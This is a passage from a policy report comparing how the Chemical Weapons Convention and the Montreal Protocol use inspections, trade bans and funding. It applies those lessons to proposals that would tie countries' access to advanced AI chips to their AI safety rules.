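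The American rule that samples can't leave the country weakens the evidence in a dispute. Inspectors can bring their own equipment and analyze a sample at the plant, but if the result is contested, the OPCW normally relies on approved laboratories in more than one country. Under the American rule, every test of an American sample has to take place in the United States, the country under suspicion. India's implementing law of 2000 also barred samples from leaving the country.

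The concentration limits matter most for ordinary chemical plants. In 2000 the convention's members agreed on guidelines that set the limit for Schedule 3 mixtures at 30 percent. But an American company whose plant makes 1,000 tonnes of a product that is 75 percent triethanolamine does not have to report it under the act. That product contains 750 tonnes of the chemical, 25 times the amount at which a plant normally has to declare it.

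Other provisions are easier to defend. A plant owner can refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", but the government can then get a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government shows that the site was properly selected and meets a few other conditions. The convention itself lets members take account of constitutional limits on searches.

The act also gives companies strong protection for trade secrets. Routine inspections generally may not cover research, pricing or patent data. If the United States has to pay damages because an inspector leaked a company's secrets, the inspector faces American sanctions for at least ten years. AI developers would probably demand similar protection, and a legislature could easily weaken the inspections when writing it.

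### Challenge inspections

The convention has a stronger procedure for suspected cheating. Under Article IX, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected government can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion.

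No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has repeatedly accused other members of violations. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury but asked the OPCW only to confirm which poison had been used.

A government has several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. It might have to reveal how it learned of a secret site. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused government had moved the evidence, that government would claim to have been cleared. It might also demand an inspection in return. In the United States, if a site's owner refuses consent, a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, so an accuser with only secret intelligence might have trouble satisfying a judge.

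The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating. But after almost 30 years without a request for one, a government planning to cheat could reasonably assume that nobody would make one. In that case, the right to request an inspection adds little to p, the chance that a violator is caught and punished.

### What Syria did as a member

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later found that Syrian government forces had carried out further chemical attacks, including one with sarin in 2017.

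The trade bans no longer applied to Syria because it was now a member, and the convention does not allow the other members to expel a state. They could refer the case to the UN Security Council, but Russia used its veto there to protect Syria, its ally. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and some of its other rights. They did not recommend that governments stop selling it certain chemicals and equipment until November 2023, ten years after it joined.

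Expelling violators would also end the inspections, which is a good reason not to do it. For a decade, OPCW experts were able to keep questioning Syria about gaps in its declaration. They knew the declaration was incomplete but could not find everything that was missing, much as nuclear inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret work (see "Nuclear exports and the demand for international inspections").

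More became known about Syria's chemical weapons after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government began to cooperate. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old government disclosed undeclared items, some of which may count as chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2026). Poor security delayed an inspection of the site until early 2026. Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a transcript, records that at least two other places inspectors had visited in 2025 might also have to be declared, and that conflict in the region had paused further visits.

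### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, so each country could leave it to others to cut CFC use and still benefit. Factories could also move to countries without limits and export from there. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol was meant to remove both incentives.

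The current text, *Article 4* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat, bans members from importing the first group of controlled substances from non-members as of January 1, 1990, and from exporting them to non-members as of January 1, 1993. The original export ban applied only to developing members, but a later amendment extended it to all members. Members must also ban imports of listed products that contain these substances, such as refrigerators, and may not subsidize exports of equipment that would help a non-member make the substances.

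Negotiators also considered banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 members decided this was not feasible, because a customs officer cannot tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board. An import ban on services from AI models trained without safety tests would face the same problem, since the output does not show how the developer trained the model.

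Article 4 allows trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and has supplied the data to show it. According to UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, members applied this exemption to Colombia in 1992, the year before it joined. A country could keep its trade by meeting the standard without signing the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption for Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals. The difference is reasonable because a country can show its CFC use with production and trade figures, but confirming that it has no chemical weapons requires inspections.

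Members used the same trade rules to extend the treaty to new chemicals. A state that has not accepted the limits on a substance counts as a non-member for that substance, even if it belongs to the protocol. The 1990 London Amendment added several solvents and other CFCs. In a government note, the Global Atmosphere Division warned that members who had not ratified the amendment or sent in data by May 12, 1993, would face a ban on trading the new substances. They could avoid the ban by showing that they complied anyway.

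These limits put more pressure on outsiders as the treaty grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country exports refrigerators worth 100 a year and would have to spend 30 a year to stop using CFCs. If treaty members buy only 20 of the 100, the country would lose less in sales by staying out than it would spend to join. If more of its customers join and members buy 60, it is better off joining too. In the earlier inequality, each new member lowers s, the share the target can replace.

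### The fund for poorer countries

Developing countries had used few CFCs and objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol gave those with low consumption per person ten extra years to meet its limits. China and India, which expected to need many more refrigerators, still refused to join until richer members offered money.

In London in 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For 2024 to 2026, members agreed on a budget of $965 million.

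A payment of 15 a year would lower the imaginary refrigerator exporter's cost of complying from 30 to 15, so it would gain by joining even when members buy only 20 of its exports. Some proposals for AI would similarly share the technology's benefits with countries that accept safety rules (see "Proposals to tie access to AI chips to a country's AI rules").

### Trade limits, money or cheap substitutes

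In 2009, the protocol became the first UN treaty with universal membership, and its members have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Researchers disagree about why it succeeded.

The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade limits a leading role in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that they made staying out unattractive and kept production from moving to non-members, and that members hardly had to use them because countries joined instead. South Korea, for example, had been expanding its CFC production, but its manufacturers depended on exports to members, and it joined in 1992. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) likewise found that the trade limits had persuaded several countries to join.

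But self-interest explains much of what the richest countries did. In "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion by 2075 and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the estimated benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion. In "The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good" (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the protocol required it. They concluded that the treaty largely recorded cuts that governments were willing to make anyway.

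Substitutes were also cheaper than industry had predicted. Edward Parson shows in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) how the treaty's expert panels brought together engineers from competing companies, who found replacements faster than almost anyone expected. Some electronics makers saved money by cleaning circuit boards differently or not at all. The treaty contributed to this, because companies had a good reason to invest in substitutes once they knew that CFCs would be illegal.

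None of these studies can reliably measure how much the trade limits, the fund and the new substitutes each contributed to the success, because all three arrived within a few years of one another. The order in which countries joined gives some clues. Rich countries that stood to benefit greatly and had capable chemical companies moved first, so neither the fund nor the threat of exclusion can explain most of their cuts. The trade limits probably mattered most for exporters such as South Korea. They were not enough for China and India, which had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves.

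The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol is a partial test of whether trade bans persuade countries to join a treaty. In 2016, members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The trade ban for countries that reject the new limits begins only in 2033, yet more than 160 members have already ratified the amendment. Some may be acting early to avoid the ban, but money, new markets for coolants and concern about the climate probably explain more of the ratifications.

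A state pressing for AI standards would face a harder case than the ozone layer. Developers have no cheap substitute for the most capable models, and a government that expects those models to make it rich or powerful may think it would lose a lot by limiting them. Trade limits and payments would have to provide incentives that self-interest and cheap substitutes provided for protecting the ozone layer.

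### Joining a treaty and complying with it

Rautenbach and Kumar write that the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade measures were effective in promoting membership. They were writing for the OPCW and offer little evidence, but their claim fits one important case, the United States. In 1997 American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, warning that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. The Senate approved it on April 24, five days before it took effect. However, the companies had reason to give a high estimate, and the military had its own reasons to support a ban, since the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons.

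The effect is hard to see elsewhere. Roughly 60 of today's 193 members joined after the Schedule 2 ban began in April 2000, so they had accepted losing that trade for a time. Syria joined under threat of attack. Egypt and Israel have stayed out because of their security dispute, and losing access to a few specialized chemicals has not changed that. Trade limits seem to have worked best on governments that had no strong reason to want the weapons.

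The Montreal Protocol's members can also put trade pressure on one another. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the following January's deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports and made international aid depend on its reporting and progress. Russia objected, but donors paid for it to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000. Aid combined with pressure could work because a lack of money was a bigger obstacle for Russia than a desire for CFCs. The same approach would have had little chance with Assad, who used chemical weapons to try to stay in power.

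The protocol relies on countries to report their own production and trade and has no routine inspections like the OPCW's. Its members can partly make up for this because CFCs collect in the atmosphere, where scientists in any country can measure them. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

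## Proposals to tie access to AI chips to a country's AI rules

Four proposals published between 2023 and 2025 would let a country buy advanced AI chips only if it held its AI developers to an agreed standard. No government has adopted any of them. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule. Its members restricted trade with countries that had not accepted its limits, but a non-member could keep its trade by showing that it met them. Under existing US chip controls, China cannot get the best chips by adopting any rule, whereas these proposals would in principle give every country a way to qualify.

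### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that enforce them. It would cover only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that its regulator could enforce them.

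One possible standard would require countries to license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, any company that trains models on a large scale, and any data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The 758 H100s in the earlier example would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, so this standard would cover far more companies than California's law, whose threshold is 100 times higher.

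National regulators would inspect the companies. This would keep most trade secrets from the international organization. A small country without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies, though it would still have to punish violations itself. But in most countries the organization would see the regulator's work and seldom the companies' own. It could easily notice a missing law or an understaffed office, but it might not notice a well-staffed regulator going easy on the country's most important company.

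Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The import ban would be as hard to apply to goods as the ban on products made with CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol's members abandoned. Members could more easily block AI services sold directly to their residents. Trager and colleagues treat a certificate as necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, so a supplier could still refuse a certified country for other reasons, which weakens the reward for certification.

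### Writing the penalties into members' own laws

When a country breaks an agreement, any member that punishes it loses some trade, while every member benefits from the deterrence, so each would rather leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making trade limits part of the standard, so that a country could be certified only if its law already barred the restricted trade with uncertified countries.

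Suppose, for illustration, that each member would lose 5 by cutting off a violator and gain 2 from the deterrence. Each would be worse off by 3, so none would act. Now suppose that a member that kept trading with the violator would lose its own certificate and, with it, trade worth 30 with the other members. It would rather cut off the violator and accept the loss of 3. Enforcement would also become the default, because a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to break or change its own law.

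This works only while the largest markets remain members. If they left and took 28 of that 30 with them, a remaining member would lose 2 by trading with the violator, less than the 3 it would lose by enforcing the ban. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important member left, others might follow, and that this version would be harder to launch than one that only asks members to pass such laws.

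A government that could no longer avoid imposing a penalty might instead lobby the organization not to withdraw the certificate. The Pressler amendment gave American presidents a similar choice, and they certified until 1989 that Pakistan had no nuclear device. An international organization might resist such pressure better than a president, but some of the same governments would sit on its board.

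Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that trade penalties work. The study found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that the main exceptions were treaties about trade and finance. This only indirectly supports attaching trade penalties to a safety agreement, although the study also found that enforcement provisions might help in other fields.

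### How Mexico lost and regained its aviation rating

The proposal draws on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits countries against them, but it cannot impose penalties. National regulators do that instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates how well foreign governments supervise their airlines and places countries that fall short in Category 2.

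In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 after finding that its aviation authority did not meet several international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. FAA experts advised the Mexican authority, Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored the top rating that September, 28 months after the downgrade. Mexico had also lost its rating in 2010 and regained it within about four months, so passing one inspection did not guarantee that it would keep the rating.

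This case fits the inequality for conditional denial well. Mexico mainly had to improve its laws, staff and training, which cost much less than losing growth in a market its airlines could not replace. Mexico also had its own reasons to want safe flights. The FAA could carry out the threat at modest cost because existing flights continued. A chip supplier could similarly stop new sales and leave chips already sold in place.

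Aviation offers weaker evidence about the whole system's effect on safety. Trager and colleagues note that yearly accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but better engines, navigation and training would have prevented many accidents under any rating system.

### The lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing and evaluates how well countries apply them. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "gray list" and the worst on a "black list". Banks and investors often become more cautious about dealing with gray-listed countries, even though the FATF does not tell governments to punish those countries.

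In "The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows" (2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Countries are often listed when they have other problems too, and a statistical study can adjust for those only imperfectly. The political scientist Julia Morse also found, in 2019, that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime.

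Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries had laws that complied with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but add that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

AI has no close equivalent of the banks, which avoid risky customers partly because their own regulators may fine them. A company that buys AI services from a badly regulated country usually faces no such risk. Insurers and cloud companies might take on the banks' role if courts or regulators held them liable. Until then, an AI list would depend more on governments to act against the countries on it.

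### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and working together to keep nonmembers from undercutting them.

The shared standard would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI agents. Developers would test each advanced model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Each member could regulate models without such capabilities however it liked, but common rules would govern whether and how developers could release models that had them.

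Chips for Peace differs from the other designs mainly by offering more to poorer countries. Members could choose from subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. These benefits would lower the cost of complying, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help design the scheme from the start, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

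Whether members share chips, model weights or online access to a model affects how well they could enforce the agreement. A country that received chips or weights could leave and keep them, a danger that O'Keefe recognizes. A country that used a model over the internet would lose access if it left, but it could also be cut off suddenly, as allied customers of Fable 5 were in June 2026. Recipients would therefore prefer chips or weights, which donors would hesitate to give because they could not take them back.

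An international body would write the standards and send experts to check compliance. Members would also evaluate one another, and the most powerful would use their own intelligence services. The body could expel a country that broke the rules, cutting it off from advanced chips and models. Members would extend their export controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models. Expulsion would probably also end inspections of that country, which is one reason the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow expulsion.

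### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would develop standards and monitor countries' compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency in a similar way.

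Each country would regulate the largest training runs, initially those above about 10²⁶ operations. Developers would notify the government and assess the risks before starting, protect the model against theft, and share test results. They might eventually need regulators' approval to release a model. Governments could apply the same chip condition at home by preventing developers that refused oversight from assembling large clusters.

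The agency would first compare companies' documents with their promises, then try remote monitoring, and later inspect the largest data centers. A country that wanted to keep buying the best chips would therefore have to accept increasingly intrusive checks.

Belfield gives several reasons why chips suit this arrangement. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The best AI chips make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, so restricting them would not affect most electronics buyers. Chips also become outdated quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, a country cut off for four years would be using chips a quarter as fast as its rivals'. Because the penalty works gradually, it is a poor way to stop a country that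 is about to train something dangerous on the chips it already has.

Members would also have a commercial reason to enforce the agreement. Belfield expects them to act against "compute havens", countries that attract developers with weak rules much as tax havens attract companies with low taxes. Large importers that lack the required rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent the pressure. Smugglers would try to get around the limits, as they already do under the present controls.

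### A limit on training led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would stop work toward AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit known for arguing that such AI would probably cause human extinction.

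The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. By comparison, the November 2026 US rule on remote access sets its threshold at about 758 H100s.

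Assuming again that chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster could therefore complete small projects but not a prohibited one in any reasonable time. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ model with 3.7 × 10²² operations, which would take the same 16 chips about 68 days. For this reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods, which Scher and colleagues call regrettable but necessary.

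The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto a technical body's recommendations. Since the council also approves challenge inspections, these rules seem to let either government block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly offsets this by protecting each side's satellites and other means of independent surveillance.

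Without supervision, non-members could not own or operate chips that might produce superintelligence. Members would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and could add economic sanctions. If a country still continued its project, they could disrupt it by other means. Scher and colleagues do not specify those means but compare them with past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements.

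They also argue that the agreement could begin with only some countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. A coalition led by both could use that time to recruit other countries by offering security and supervised access to AI, or to hold back those that refused.

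The argument is persuasive about supply, because with the United States and China on the same side, a third country would have nowhere else to buy advanced chips in quantity, so the replaceable share, s, would be close to zero. It is less persuasive about chips that countries already own. A few hundred H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ limit within months, and the coalition would have to find them in a country that admitted no inspectors.

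| Design | Standard | Who checks | Penalty for breaking it | Reward | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Minimum rules for civilian AI in national law | The organization audits countries | Loss of certificate | AI trade with members; eligibility for chips | Limits on AI imports from them and chip exports to them |
| Chips for Peace | Common rules on catastrophic risks | International experts, other members, national intelligence | Expulsion | Chips, models and shared benefits | No chips or high-risk models except on members' terms |
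| Secure Chips Agreement | Oversight of the largest training runs | International AI Agency | No new advanced chips | Advanced chips | No new advanced chips until they comply |
| MIRI draft | No training above 10²⁴ operations; limits on research | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence | Sanctions, then stronger measures | Security and supervised access to AI | Export controls, then sanctions |

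### China as a rival supplier

China could undermine any of these plans by selling chips to countries that other suppliers had refused. In 2024 Belfield judged that China was years, if not decades, from making advanced chips without foreign help. O'Keefe warned that if China succeeded, Chips for Peace would be much weaker unless it admitted China. Since then Beijing has turned away hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, apparently to help its own manufacturers.

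Chinese companies could undermine such export controls without matching Nvidia's chips, because a country that could afford the electricity might manage with a larger number of weaker ones. For now, however, Huawei has few chips to spare for other countries.

Admitting China would remove the rival supplier but give Beijing a say over the standard. The MIRI draft accepts this tradeoff. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely, and argues that China would still be better off than under the present controls because it could get the chips by complying. But that agency would decide whether China had complied, and Beijing would have little reason to trust its decision.

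### The lack of an agreed standard

A certifier needs standards to check compliance against, and the proposals address this need differently. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments agree on the certifying organization's structure within six months of a summit and work out the standards separately. Belfield expects tests of new models to produce evidence that persuades governments the risks are real. Scher and colleagues rely on limits on things that inspectors can count.

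Counting the operations used to train a model is easier to verify than testing every model for danger, but it is less precise. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would block a large model that only translates languages, but could allow a smaller one that helps design toxins. Even with testing, two laboratories might disagree about what a result means.

Governments could start with requirements that outsiders can check, such as notifying a regulator of large training runs and giving testers access. The first certificates would then mainly show that officials were able to carry out inspections.

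### When the leading countries don't follow the rules

No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models. When Belfield wrote, a presidential order required them to report their largest training runs and share safety results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have their own rules, but states do not control exports.

An honest certifier would have to refuse the United States a certificate. Members would then have to stop buying American AI, though few could do without it, and the main supplier of AI chips would be outside the agreement. Members would probably make an exception for the United States. FATF has had a similar problem. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for tracking who really owns companies but never put it on the gray list. It also suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite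 Ukraine's requests.

The MIRI draft at least binds both leading countries to the same limits, while the other plans apply best to private companies. O'Keefe worries that governments may be lenient with developers they consider important to national security, or may build advanced AI themselves.

### Safety as a cover for trade advantage

Governments outside these agreements could suspect that the safety rules are meant to protect the members' own industries. Recent American policy gives them reason to. For example, the November 2026 rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia, and the US government takes a 25 percent share of certain chip sales to China.

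Mexico's aviation downgrade could have raised the same suspicion, because it kept Mexican airlines from adding flights while their American competitors still could. But it also hurt American airlines that sold seats on Mexican flights, and Mexico knew what it had to fix. The FAA's decision to restore the rating is better evidence of its motives than its statements at the time of the downgrade.

A commercial motive can make a threat more credible, since companies that gain from a trade restriction will press the government to enforce it. But once the target country complies, companies that won customers while it was uncertified will lobby against restoring its certificate. An agreement could reduce this risk by setting deadlines for a new inspection and letting the country appeal to someone other than its competitors. Trager and colleagues would also reserve seats on the organization's board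 for countries without leading AI companies.

### World Trade Organization law

The main World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods generally forbids members from banning imports or exports. It allows exceptions for measures needed to protect life or health, if they aren't arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. WTO judges consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a reasonable alternative would restrict trade less.

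Trager and colleagues think limits based on an agreed international standard would probably pass, as long as they reduced the risk. That condition could be difficult to meet while experts disagree about which rules make AI safer. The fourth test is a particular problem for certifying countries rather than individual models. If a developer in an uncertified country had models that passed every test members apply to their own, it could argue that testing each model would protect the public equally well and restrict trade less.

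The WTO has decided a similar case, over a US law that barred shrimp from countries the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's goal but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had given some countries three years to adapt and others only four months. It had also excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods only because the country of origin lacked a certificate. The United States then began accepting comparably effective foreign programs, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised system in 2001. An AI agreement could follow this precedent by giving countries equal time to adapt, accepting different laws that work equally well, and letting individual developers that meet the standard buy chips even if their country is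 not certified.

A government could instead use the national security exception, which covers any action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States has long argued that it alone can judge what is necessary. WTO panels disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and again in 2022, when they rejected the security defense for American tariffs on steel and aluminum. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the Appellate Body, which had stopped working because Washington had blocked new judges, so the rulings never took effect. China filed a complaint against the chip controls in December 2022.

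WTO law is therefore unlikely to stop a powerful country from restricting chip sales, but the country's choice of legal argument still matters. Under the health exception, it has to show that its rule is fair and that other countries can meet it. The security exception requires much less, but a government that uses it implies that the chips themselves are the danger, so the target country may doubt that adopting a safety standard would restore its supply.

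### How the events of 2026 changed the prospects

The International AI Organization would now have more national rules to work with. The European Commission can enforce its duties on frontier developers, and Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits. But Trump's opposition to international regulation of AI makes American membership unlikely for now. The EU could begin with import rules, without the United States, because it already sets conditions for selling AI models in its market.

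The arrangement with the Emirates is encouraging for Chips for Peace because a government accepted new obligations in return for chips, although those obligations concerned export controls. The loss of Fable 5 hurt the plan's prospects. Allies that could not prevent an American cutoff have reason to ask for a vote on future ones, and O'Keefe's plan needs their cooperation because they control parts of the chip supply chain.

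Some of the tools needed for the Secure Chips Agreement now exist. Nvidia tracks chips in many foreign data centers, and Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. BIS already considers some countries' export controls when it reviews license applications. It could consider their AI safety rules in the same way, but has not announced plans to.

Trump and Xi's dialogue on AI and their planned channel for incidents resemble the confidence-building steps that Scher and colleagues would start with. But Scher and colleagues' draft would also require the two leaders to halt most frontier development, and Trump has rejected even slowing it down. Developers have also released more models with open weights, and limiting new training would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.
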